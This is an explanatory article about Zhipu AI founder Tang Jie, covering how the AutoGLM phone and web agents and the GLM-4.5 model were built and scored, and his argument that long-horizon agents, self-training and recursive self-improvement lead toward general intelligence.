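# Tang Jie on AI agents and AutoGLM as a path to general intelligence

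## Tang Jie, Zhipu and how AutoGLM works

Tang Jie is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that uses the name Z.ai abroad. Zhipu makes GLM, a family of large language models, and AutoGLM, a system that uses those models to operate a phone or a web browser on a person's behalf. Tang sees such systems as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

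Tang received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006, the year he launched AMiner, a search engine for academic papers and their authors. The university credits him with leading the development of Wu Dao, an AI model for text, images and video. Its second version had ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, the laboratory behind AMiner. Tang founded the company in June 2019 with two colleagues from the group, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, and it listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026.

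According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), the founders split the work, with Tang in charge of technology, Zhang Peng running the commercial side as chief executive, and Liu Debing handling capital as chairman. AutoGLM has its own technical lead, Liu Xiao, who is first author of the paper that introduced it; Tang is the last author. At the launch of AutoGLM 2.0 in August 2025, the slogan about one user plus "N" agents came from Zhang and the design principles came from Liu Xiao, so neither is evidence of what Tang thinks.

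### An errand from instruction to last tap

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software over many steps. When a user asks for a coffee, an agent places the order rather than explaining how to do it, as a chatbot might. A GUI agent works by tapping, typing and scrolling in the graphical user interface (the screens, buttons and text boxes that people use).

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *AutoGLM*, demonstrated the idea with an instruction to order a hot coconut latte with half sugar from the chain Luckin Coffee through the Chinese delivery app Meituan. For an order like this, the agent would roughly open Meituan, read the home screen, tap the search box, type the chain's name and open a branch. It would then scroll to the coconut latte, select hot and half sugar, add the drink to the basket, check the delivery address and tap to place the order. The screen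 changes after each action, sometimes unexpectedly (an advertisement pops up, the drink has sold out), so the agent has to check it again before choosing the next action. The user may have to step in for the final tap because it spends money. The *AutoGLM* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists payments and log-ins among the points where AutoGLM needs a person.

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same circle, describes the loop mathematically. At step *t* the agent receives a state, made up of a screenshot and a structured list of the elements on the screen. It chooses an action from a small set: tap, swipe, type, long press, launch an app, go home, go back, wait or finish. The phone then moves to a new state. The agent gets a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Learning is slow because an agent that orders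 a latte with the wrong amount of sugar gets the same reward as one that never opens the app.

### Separating the plan from the tap

At each step of the errand, the agent must solve two problems. Planning is deciding what to do next, such as choosing half sugar. Grounding is finding where on the screen to do it. An "end-to-end" agent solves both at once and outputs a click at, say, pixel coordinates (823, 684).

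Liu and colleagues separated planning from grounding with an intermediate interface. The planner describes an element in words, such as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and a separate model, the grounder, looks at the screen and converts that description into coordinates. They split the work because language models already planned better than they grounded, and most errors came from picking the wrong element on the page. The two skills also need different training, since a planner has to be flexible and recover from mistakes, while a grounder has to be accurate. Software can easily generate training examples for the grounder in bulk from ordinary screens.

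The team tested the split on OpenAI models. Working from screenshots, GPT-4o's success rate on a web benchmark rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, and the older GPT-4 vision preview's rose from 18.8% to 36.4%. With text input alone, the gain was smaller, from 14.3% to 18.1%. The planners were the same before and after, so the improvement came from the interface and Zhipu's grounder.

### New tasks from failed ones

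A better grounder can't fix a bad plan, and the team could not retrain OpenAI's planners, so it trained its own. It started with behaviour cloning, in which a model imitates recorded demonstrations step by step. After training on about 1,000 demonstrations, GLM-4-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, scored 22.4% on the same web benchmark, but the team had no more demonstrations to use. Expert demonstrations also contain few mistakes, so a model that copies them gets little practice at recovering from its own.

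The next stage was online reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks on working websites and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty. The team's method, WebRL, creates them by rewriting instructions the agent failed to carry out into simpler or more complicated variants. For example, if the agent fails to name a shop's three best-selling products for January, an easier variant might ask it only to open the sales report. A critic model filters the variants, the agent attempts the remaining ones in the next round, and the cycle repeats. The team calls this a self-evolving curriculum because the tasks change along with the agent.

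Changing the tasks during training can cause what the paper calls policy distribution drift, in which each update pulls the agent away from what it had learned before. WebRL limits how far one update may shift the agent's probabilities over actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It also replays earlier experience, filtered by the agent's own confidence. Liu and colleagues removed these parts in turn and found that the agent needed them to improve steadily.

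### The 2024 scores

The team reported four sets of results for the finished system.

| Test | Contents | AutoGLM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAB-WebArena-Lite | 165 tasks on replica websites | 55.2% | 18.2% |
| OpenTable | 200 restaurant bookings on the live site | 96.2% | 62.6% |
| AndroidLab | 138 tasks in nine phone apps | 36.2% | 31.2% |
| Chinese apps | Common errands in seven apps, on real phones | 89.7% | – |

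The first row, the best-known result, needs careful reading because it compares a specialist with a generalist. AutoGLM had trained in these environments, which are replicas of sites for shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, a code repository and maps. GPT-4o had not, and it also ran as an end-to-end agent. With Zhipu's grounder attached, GPT-4o reached 27.3%, which closes about a quarter of the 37-point gap to AutoGLM but still leaves a large one.

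Automatic scoring adds some error. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand the failures of GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model. In each of four settings, the scorer had rejected 9 to 14 real successes, which lowered the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. AutoGLM's true rate may have been above 55.2% for the same reason, although an agent that trains on these sites has ample opportunity to learn the accepted format. GPT-5.5 scored at most 31% in the audit before correction. It was limited to 25 actions per task and used different prompts, so the scores don't rank the two agents, but the gap hints at how much practice on the test sites helps.

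AutoGLM's results are more modest on *AndroidLab* (2024), which combines 93 tasks that change something on the phone with 45 that ask for information stored on it. A program checks the screen data for proof that each task was completed. AutoGLM completed about seven more of the 138 tasks than GPT-4o. It scored far higher on Chinese apps, at 89.7%, but its team chose those errands from frequent uses, and human judges scored them. That score is decent evidence that AutoGLM could order coffee in 2024, but it shows little about phone tasks in general.

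Phone results improved a lot within a year. Xu and colleagues reached 53.6% on AndroidLab in September 2025 with a 9-billion-parameter GLM model, and 80.2% on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps. Their method runs the same task several times and grades each attempt against the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the group teaches nothing. So a task that produces only failures for two passes through the data gets a lower chance of selection for three more, and then drops out for good. WebRL treated failures as raw material for new tasks; MobileRL cuts its losses, because each attempt ties up a simulated phone. The method also stores rare successes on hard tasks for reuse, and it discounts successes that took a roundabout route:

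adjusted reward = reward × (1 − α × (*T* − *T*min) / *T*)

Here *T* is the number of steps the attempt took, *T*min is the number of steps in the shortest success on that task, and α sets how strong the discount is. With α at 0.5, an agent that takes 20 steps when the shortest success took 10 earns 0.75 instead of 1.

### From the user's phone to the cloud

The AutoGLM team dates its first working release to 25 October 2024, after eighteen months of development in which early versions often got stuck in loops. In November the agent sent a "red packet", a digital gift of money, by tapping through the payment screens. A research version, which the AI Agent Index lists as the "reflection" release, followed in March 2025. It browsed the web to investigate a question at length, while the original mostly carried out everyday tasks.

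AutoGLM 2.0 followed on 20 August 2025. The earlier agent took over the user's own screen, so the user could not use the phone while the agent did a task such as ordering lunch. Version 2.0 gives the agent a virtual phone or computer on Zhipu's servers. Gong (2025) explains in *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* that the user can play a game on the real phone in the meantime. The team says it also did not want an agent acting recklessly on someone's real phone or personal WeChat account. On a cloud phone, people can replay and audit each action, or intervene. Under Liu Xiao's principles for the product, which start from the same design, the agent should work around the clock, even when its user is offline, and should not occupy the user's screen or computing power.

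zhangxinyue (2025), in *Zhipu Unveils AI Agent Apps*, reported a launch score of 48.1 on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, and described it as far ahead of competitors. The same figure appears in Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ComputerRL*, a paper with Tang as last author whose method went into AutoGLM. If that is where the number comes from, it belongs to a 9-billion-parameter research model and not to the full product. It is also not a pure GUI score, since the model could call programming interfaces that an automated process had written for individual applications, as well as click. The lead was real but depended on the version of the test. On the original OSWorld, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30.7%. On the revised OSWorld-Verified it scored 43.9%, against 47.3% for the Zhipu model.

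Both figures are now far below the best scores. On 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, working through the screen alone, and the best system of any type at 90.2%. Researchers have moved on to longer tasks with *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Scores on the new tasks are rising too. Steel's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, on a run with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% for that model, a figure that includes credit for partly finished tasks.

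Zhipu then released the phone agent openly, on 8 December 2025 according to Liu and colleagues' project page. The release included a 9-billion-parameter model that anyone may download and run, the surrounding software, and demonstrations in more than 50 Chinese apps, among them WeChat, Taobao and Meituan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI open-sources AutoGLM* (2025). The software controls an Android phone through a standard developer tool, over a cable or a network. According to the model card, *AutoGLM-Phone-9B*, it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and hands log-ins and verification codes to a person. The card restricts the project to research and education, even though the model has a permissive MIT licence. The AutoGLM team justified the release by arguing that phone control should not stay with a few manufacturers, and that companies running the agent on their own machines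 keep their chats, payments and logs private.

### GLM-4.5, the model underneath

AutoGLM 2.0 ran on GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025, and on GLM-4.5V, a related model that also reads images. According to Caixin Global, Zhipu had decided to focus on coding tools that carry out tasks and to put less weight on conversation. The technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), measures a generalist model by three abilities. "Agentic" ability means using external tools and interacting with the outside world. "Reasoning" means solving multi-step problems in fields such as mathematics and science. "Coding" means doing software engineering on real projects, such as fixing a reported bug in a large program.

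These goals shaped the training from an early stage. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any moment. Zhipu first trained it on 23 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of general text and code, then added entire code repositories and their histories of faults and fixes, synthetic reasoning, and large numbers of synthetic records of agents at work. Over these stages it lengthened the training sequences from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, which matters for agents because the record of a task grows as they work.

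Zhipu then trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, and distilled them into a single final model by training it on millions of examples the experts had produced. Coding had no separate expert and fell partly under reasoning and partly under agent tasks.

For reinforcement learning on agent tasks, Zhipu chose web search and programming because software can check the outcome. A search run earned a reward if its final answer was right, and a programming run was judged mainly by tests on its code. A badly formatted tool call ended the run with a reward of zero. Such training is slow, so the team worked in rounds. When progress levelled off, it trained a new starting model on the improved model's outputs instead of the original examples, then resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The team also found that accuracy on hard web searches rose smoothly as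 the agent took more browsing steps.

On TAU-bench, where the model serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, GLM-4.5 scored 70.1%, close to Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 77.8% on a test of calling software functions correctly, the best result of the models compared. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, it scored 26.4%, above Claude Opus 4 (18.8%) but well below OpenAI's o3 (49.7%). Its average across these agent tests ranked second, behind o3. It also resolved 64.2% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 52 programming tasks that human experts supervised, GLM-4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 40.4% of cases and lost in 50.0%.

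These were strong results for a model that anyone could download in mid-2025. But none of the tests involves a phone screen, so they measure the planning and tool use behind AutoGLM but not its ability to find the right button. Zhipu's later models in the same line include GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from summer 2026.

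## Why Tang Jie thinks agents lead to general intelligence

GLM-4.5 put tool use and programming ahead of conversation, as does Tang's argument about AGI. He thinks a model that only talks has little left to gain, while one that acts gets feedback from the world, can take on longer and longer jobs, and can eventually build its own successor. Tang made this argument in parts, some of which changed over time, in talks from 2024, a speech in January 2026, a post on X in May and a letter to Zhipu's staff in July.

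### The phone agent as a rung on a ladder

Tang gave an invited talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on 9 May 2024, according to ICLR's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*. ChatGLM was Zhipu's chatbot, and AutoGLM was first released five months after the talk. Tang's slides for the talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, include an early example in which an agent switches a phone's display to light mode.

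Near the end, Tang drew a ladder from language models to AGI as he saw it in 2024. The first step is a chatbot that handles text, and the second is one that also handles images. The third is a "multimodal virtual assistant (GUI agent)" that operates a phone or computer, followed by a robot and then AGI with a question mark. The labels beside the ladder run from "passively invoked" to "proactive".

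Tang gave tool use a similar role. He presented a version of GLM-4 that plans a task, uses a web browser or runs Python code, reads the result and revises its plan. He also showed AgentTuning, a training method whose data is 20% records of agents doing tasks and 80% ordinary chat, so that a model learns to act without losing its general abilities.

Two planned projects went further. GLM-OS would put a language model at the centre of a computer, with memory and the ability to reflect on its own work. GLM-zero would learn by instructing and criticising itself. Tang called GLM-zero "our plan since 2019", so self-training was part of his programme years before AutoGLM.

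Later that year, Tang devoted more space to phone errands in *GLM*, a set of slides in Chinese. His examples included finding a woman's wallet priced at 100 to 300 yuan with free delivery, and repeating the user's latest takeaway order. He also expanded on the operating-system idea. The context window (the text a model can take in at once) would serve as working memory and a knowledge base as the disk, with agents in place of applications. The slides end with a forecast that AI would "soon" surpass people on general problems by teaching itself, which Tang defined, as of 2023, as within 5 to 20 years.

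### Who called AutoGLM the path to AGI

*Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent* (Liu Baodan, 2024), a report on a company event of 29 November 2024, makes the boldest claim about AutoGLM and AGI, calling AutoGLM and its desktop counterpart, GLM-PC, "essential paths towards AGI" for Zhipu. The phrase is Liu's paraphrase, in an article built on remarks by the chief executive, Zhang Peng, so it is decent evidence of the company's position and perhaps of Zhang's, but not of Tang's. Zhang did call agents the prototype of an operating system based on a language model, an idea that had been in Tang's slides since May.

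Zhipu's five-level roadmap to AGI has a different spokesman, the chief operating officer Zhang Fan. As QbitAI (2024) reported from a conference that December, the levels are:

1. language
2. solving complex problems
3. using tools
4. self-learning
5. surpassing humans

Level three of the roadmap includes agents that operate phones and computers, as well as agents that call software directly. Level five includes the ability to investigate scientific laws and the origin of the world. Tang's Chinese slides end with almost the same words and have a page headed "AGI levels", so he probably contributed to the roadmap, but Zhang Fan is the person on record presenting it.

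### The bet on coding

Tang explained his change of direction at the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading. It came partly from disappointment with chatbots. Zhipu had rushed to launch one in 2023, but a dozen large models were already on the market, and none drew as many users as expected. Tang had predicted that chat would replace search, but it did not. He told the summit's panel that chat alone does not solve real problems, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

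In early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. Tang concluded that even excellent work on chat would only let Zhipu match DeepSeek, perhaps with a little more personality or emotion. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie on DeepSeek*, he said this approach might be "nearing its limit" and that the next one would let each person use AI to do specific tasks.

In the speech printed in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang said Zhipu saw two ways to get there. It could improve the model's reasoning and combine that with coding and agents, or it could have the model interact more with its environment and help directly with research, for instance by writing long reports. After what he called intense internal debates, Zhipu prioritized the first option but didn't drop the second.

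Tang's case for coding rests partly on feedback. Reinforcement learning used to depend on human ratings, which are noisy and cover few situations. Coding avoids both problems because tests can replace human judges, as in GLM-4.5's training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tang also described programming as an agent's most basic ability, because running a finished program amounts to taking one or more actions, so a model that practises coding is also practising action.

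Tang gave the example of users who, after the release of GLM-4.5, asked it to build a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a one-sentence prompt, including the interface, the scoring and the system behind the game. The model produced too many bugs. In response, Zhipu collected a large number of real programming environments and trained the model in them, which Tang credited for its later gains in coding.

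He also said the method is weak because tasks with checkable answers are running out and a person still has to judge whether a web page looks good. He hoped to solve this with a machine that sets its own training tasks and rewards. He called scaling, the practice of adding more data and computing power, a good but lazy method.

Tang distinguished three things to scale: data and model size, the time a model spends thinking, and the environments in which it teaches itself. Agents belong to the third, which makes them more than a product in his argument. An agent that tries to fix a program or book a table learns what happens when it gets something wrong, and it can keep generating such experience after the supply of good text has run out.

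In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang then said that AI would have "achieved an occupation" once it could complete people's long tasks inside their phones and computers. Maintaining a program for a year, for example, is closer to a job than fixing one bug. Speakers at the summit agreed on the turn towards agents. In *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, Du (2026) reported similar views from Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, and a prediction by Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, that AI would soon train AI.

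### Tang's own words on AutoGLM

Tang has said little in public about AutoGLM. His fullest comments come from the January speech, where he mentioned the 9-billion-parameter model that Zhipu had just released openly. He praised how fast it operated devices, but said that training it on so much agent data may have weakened its general language and reasoning abilities, and that it was no longer a completely general model. He said that strengthening a larger agent without this damage was still an unsolved problem. AgentTuning had addressed the same problem two years earlier by mixing agent records with chat.

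Tang was describing one small model. Even if that model is not general, agents could still lead to general intelligence, on his view, if the experience of acting makes larger models more capable. He thought this was happening to a limited degree. He said that training across many real environments had given Zhipu's agents some ability to carry skills over to new situations, though still far from the ideal.

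Tang thought AI would do better to act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send commands to another, than by tapping on buttons designed for people. A food-delivery company, for example, could let an agent place an order with one command instead of using a search box and a basket. But many apps don't yet offer an API, so Tang wanted agents to use APIs where they exist and operate the screen as a person would where they don't.

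Tang had also begun to consider tasks larger than a single errand. He described an agent that follows discussion of Tsinghua on the social network Xiaohongshu around the clock, sorts it into themes and writes a document. Nobody can watch a phone for that long, so the agent has to work in the background.

### A bug-hunter that never tires

By May 2026, Tang's main concern was task length. In a post on X, which NetEase republished in full in English and Chinese, he wrote that the year's most likely breakthrough would be in long-horizon tasks, meaning extended jobs that a model completes by interacting with its environment. He suggested that the true value of language models might lie in such tasks.

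Tang asked readers to imagine a model that hunts for security flaws in software day and night. He argued that the model is learning the intuition and methods of a professional hacker, though the process looks like search. It can then apply what it has learned, and perhaps collect the rewards that companies pay through platforms such as HackerOne. He added that if AI can displace hackers, ordinary programmers should expect a large effect too.

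The example suits his argument because hunting for flaws takes many steps, most of which lead nowhere, and a worker that doesn't tire has an advantage. The result is also fairly easy to check, since a working exploit shows that the flaw exists. Jobs such as managing a team or writing a good novel have no comparable test, so the example is weaker evidence about those.

Tang expected long tasks to lead to autonomous agent systems, groups of agents that run without step-by-step direction. A year earlier, people in the industry had been discussing the "one-person company", in which a founder uses AI to do work that used to require a staff. Tang now predicted the "None Person Company". Its abbreviation, NPC, is also the video game term for a character that no player controls, and he joked that people might all end up as NPCs.

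### Memory, learning and judgement without a new paradigm

A company without people needs agents that remember what they have done, learn from it and notice their own mistakes. Tang wrote that he used to think these abilities would take "massive paradigm shifts" and years of research. By May he thought engineering tricks were producing them. As recently as the January panel, he had said that memory or continual learning could set off the next paradigm shift, which he expected in 2026.

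For memory, Tang pointed to context windows of a million tokens or more and to retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. A million tokens is roughly eight times the length GLM-4.5 was trained on, so an agent can keep much more of a project in its context and look up the rest.

Continual learning is harder, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. Tang did not say that anyone had solved this, but he argued that frequent releases could do the same job. Leading developers already updated their models monthly, he said, and if they reached weekly updates by 2027, the result would "effectively function as continual learning". That would mostly satisfy a user who needs an agent to know last week's software, but the argument doesn't cover an agent that has to learn one company's habits within days.

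He called self-judgement the most elusive of these abilities, and pointed to early signs that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were correcting themselves. In the post's closing summary, he called self-judgement "the tipping point" without explaining why. A likely reason is that errors compound when agents work in a chain, as Yang Qiang, a computer scientist on the January panel, had warned. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. An agent that catches most of its errors could keep going much longer.

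### The definition and the three mountains

Tang turned these ideas into company strategy in a letter to staff dated 11 July 2026, titled "The Giant Wave Has Arrived" and published in 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). He argued that the real business opportunities come when technology raises the upper limit of intelligence, and that adjusting products matters much less. Zhipu would therefore spend the next two years on AGI research and not chase short-term income from applications.

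The letter defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, not that of one genius. Such a system should be able to create knowledge as original as the theory of relativity, and Tang makes this the only standard for having reached AGI. In the May post, he had credited that standard to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

The definition supports the argument for agents. The sum of human intelligence looks more like a society than an individual genius, with specialists who divide the work and check one another, and groups of agents fit that description naturally. In the May post, Tang wrote that if long tasks and self-training are the road to AGI, then AGI should mean collective intelligence. Someone who thinks of AGI as a single very capable mind has less reason to accept that agent groups lead to it. The relativity test is harder to adjust, since it requires a discovery however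 the system is built.

Three "mountains" stand on the way to this summit.

Long-horizon tasks now extend to planning and action over weeks, months or even years. Tang repeats his reasoning from the bug-hunting example, that a model learns how a top security expert thinks and the machine's endurance then multiplies that skill. Zhipu plans to build agents that can divide a goal such as designing a new cancer drug into thousands of smaller tasks, and that learn and remember throughout the project. This requires a new memory architecture, so Tang evidently did not think longer context windows were enough.

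In **autonomous agent systems**, Tang expects groups of agents to direct themselves, work together and run around the clock. He now calls the "None Person Company" a "fully automated company". He argues that such systems are within reach because the problems of memory, continual learning and self-judgement are gradually being solved, for the reasons he gave in May. Zhipu wants to build a society of thousands of agents with different skills and "personalities", which would debate, review one another's code and allocate resources.

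Tang calls **self-evolution** the hardest mountain and the most tempting. A model would write its own code, clean and generate its own data, and then train on the results. This may waste computing power, but it saves human labour and time, which he considers scarcer, and the developer that iterates fastest pulls ahead. He adds that high-quality human data is close to running out. Zhipu's response includes synthetic data factories, contests in which AI systems produce new knowledge by competing, and a sealed environment in which a system can rewrite its own code.

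The bet on coding matters here because a model that can write and test software can write the software that trains the next model. If the next model codes better, it can improve the process again, starting a loop of recursive self-improvement. Without this step, agents would still be very useful, but their abilities would improve only as fast as human engineers could improve them.

Tang's evidence for the last mountain is weaker than his reasoning. In May he wrote that he suspected models like Claude had reached a basic level of self-training, and mentioned a rumour that Anthropic would have a cluster of two million chips. The July letter stated that AI training AI "has taken shape", and argued that clusters of one or two million chips were very likely meant for it. But a company could want that many chips to serve its customers or to train models in the ordinary way.

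Tang drew on a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, for the step beyond AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). As he retells it, superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever exceeded human level, as long as computing power kept growing. If the number of running AGI systems grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million of them after five years, which implies a start from about 1,000. They would share one underlying mind, think a hundred times more efficiently and copy experience freely, and together they would form a superintelligence. The scenario assumes that human-level systems already exist, so it supports Tang's view of what large groups of agents could become but does not explain how to build the first such system.

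TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and "extreme safety governance" as the plan's priorities.

### What happened to the phone agent

In 2024, AutoGLM had its own rung on the ladder. By January 2026, it was one example among several in a speech mostly about coding and how machines learn, and neither the May post nor the July letter mentions it. By the summer, Tang was writing about software flaws, automated companies and models that train themselves. His slides had listed self-learning as a goal since 2019, and he mostly changed his view of which kind of practice would get a model there.

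Seeing the screen still matters to Tang, but for a broader reason. NetEase reported in May that he had promised a model with built-in vision and sound within months, arguing that an agent must perceive its environment to finish a long task in it. In January he had said that this kind of perception would let AI work for long stretches on phones and computers, and later in the physical world, which is the same order as in his 2024 ladder.

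## Whether the results support his case

In July 2026, Tang was mostly inferring from other companies that AI could train AI. On 17 September he published a result from Zhipu itself. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of putting a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, into service on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and the system had become about three times as fast. This is the best evidence he has offered so far, but it could mean either that agents are moving towards AGI as Tang defines it, by the relativity test, or only that they are getting better at automating work that people specify.

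### The September result

The work concerned inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Tang said that GLM-5.3-Flash went from its first run on the Chinese chips to handling all its live traffic on them in two weeks, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (from the Chinese edition of Wallstreetcn). Throughput, the amount of text the system can process per second, rose 3.2 times in that period. Zhipu's technical blog puts the gain at three times the initial baseline in under two weeks, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). The difference is probably rounding. The claim that the agent did most of the work is Tang's own, as reported by the business news service Yicai.

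The job was hard because the chips had little memory and slow connections between them, some of the necessary software didn't exist, and engineers often had to guess at what the documentation left out. The system also had to handle images and requests of up to a million tokens. Zhipu says the cost per token ended up close to that of mainstream Nvidia hardware. Under the anonymous name Ox-Alpha, the model then processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days on two public platforms, so the system worked at scale.

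### How dense feedback works

Tang's main lesson in the post was that the agent got stuck because it couldn't diagnose why something had become worse, and rarely because it couldn't write the code. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes the post in detail.

If the agent changes the system and throughput falls by 20%, it can tell that something went wrong, but not which part of the system is responsible, which of its assumptions was wrong or what to measure next. Tang compared this to a sparse reward in reinforcement learning, which also slows a phone agent's training. A full speed test takes hours, so trying changes at random is very slow.

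Zhipu built tools that let the agent work as an experienced engineer would, by looking at a timeline of the system's operations, testing one component alone or comparing the outputs of two modules. Zhipu called the results dense feedback. The tools check whether a calculation is correct, measure where time is spent and find which option is fastest under given conditions. Each signal has to be local (tied to a particular thread or piece of code, for example), easy to obtain and objectively checkable. Zhipu's team warned against giving the agent every log and measurement, because that can make it harder to choose the next step.

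One fault shows how this helps. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new word. The system has to move this cache between stages of its work. The transfer should happen in the background, while other software sends pieces of text to the specialised parts of the model that process them.

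The agent found that the two operations never overlapped, and that in some situations the transfer added more than 30% overhead. It traced the function calls from Python into C++ and found that one code path was holding a lock that lets only one thread of a Python program run at a time, which kept the transfer waiting. After the agent changed the code, the overhead fell below 1%.

A timeline shows that two operations are running one after the other, which a 20% drop in throughput would not have revealed. This narrows the search to the code that should run them together. Measuring the same transfer again then shows whether the repair worked, without hours of testing.

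The agent also fixed small rounding errors that were building up in the calculations for very long texts, which it traced by comparing different ways of running the same computation. The open-source project Flash Linear Attention has since accepted the correction, which gives it some outside confirmation. The agent then reorganised a small program that was doing the same calculation four times, making it 1.71 times as fast with techniques it had extracted from existing open-source code.

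These repairs explain only part of the threefold gain. Removing a 30% overhead makes a system about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, and only where the overhead occurred. The 1.71-fold gain applies to one small program. 华尔街见闻 also credits Zhipu's team with larger design choices, such as recomputing some data to save memory and storing the cache at lower numerical precision. No published comparison shows how quickly the same engineers would have worked without the agent. The repairs are good evidence that an agent can find subtle faults in a large system, but weaker evidence of how much it sped up the project.

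### A small loop, and what would make it recursive

Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement (RSI), but that the smallest loop already existed, in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. The GLM team also said it had not reached the stage where AI designs and trains the next model by itself, according to 澎湃新闻.

A faster serving system does not make GLM-5.3 better at engineering. It could still improve later models indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to make huge numbers of attempts, and more efficient inference would allow more of them. Tang stressed another route, in which each task an agent finishes, together with the tools for checking it, can become training material for its successor. That is plausible, since GLM-4.5 was already trained on tasks with checkable answers, but he has not yet shown that a later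 GLM model improved because of this work.

钛媒体's December 2026 overview, *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？*, describes a useful test for the missing step, proposed by Guo Quanwei, technology chief of the start-up StartLux. He reserves the name RSI for cases in which the improved AI also becomes better at improving AI. Passing that test would take at least two rounds. In the first, an agent would help build a new model. In the second, the new model would do the same kind of work better because of that help. Zhipu has published one round, which changed the serving system, not the model's abilities.

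The September result tests only one part of Zhipu's plan, which is improving infrastructure. The company also wants models to generate and filter their own training data, and agents to turn real tasks into training environments, attempt them and write the programs that check the answers. The week before Tang's post, it raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it to RSI, according to 凤凰网. The fundraising gave Tang a commercial reason to publish early progress, although his caveat made the post more cautious than many of the headlines.

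### Who chooses the problem

In September, people chose the goal, designed the feedback and reviewed the riskiest changes. Tang thinks engineers will increasingly do this sort of work instead of solving each problem themselves. Zhou Huichi, a doctoral student at University College London who studies self-improving agents, sees this human involvement as a reason to doubt that AI is developing itself.

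Zhou told 钛媒体's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* in September that AI was already good at writing code, running experiments and analysing results, which make up the middle of a research project. It was weak at the two ends, choosing a question worth asking and deciding where to go next. He pictured all possible ideas as a square packed with balls, each an idea people have already had. Models are good at finding gaps between the balls and fitting smaller ones into them. The hard part is leaving the square, which Tang's relativity test requires.

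He also asked how anyone would know that a system had really improved. If an AI modifies itself until it does better on tasks A, B and C, it may do no better on D, E and F, or even get worse. This objection only partly applies to Zhipu's result, because a serving system that handles three times as much text is useful whether or not the agent can do anything else. But if Tang wants to use the result as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, he needs to show that the agent's skill at diagnosis carries over to other work.

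On the January panel, the computer scientist Yang Qiang suggested tracking progress on this problem through four stages of agents, defined by who sets the goal and who makes the plan. He said people still did both, and most agents were "just glorified prompt languages". He expected models to learn from watching how people work until they could do both themselves. By September, Zhipu's agent had moved some way beyond his first stage, because it chose many of its own diagnostic steps, but it had not chosen the goal of making GLM-5.3-Flash faster.

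Lin Junyang of Alibaba wanted agents to go further in the same direction. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he said users should be able to give an agent a vague instruction and let it make decisions over a long period. Eventually the environment, rather than a person, might prompt the model to act. He considered this an important next step, but said it brought a risk that a model would do something wrong, which worried him more than a model saying something wrong.

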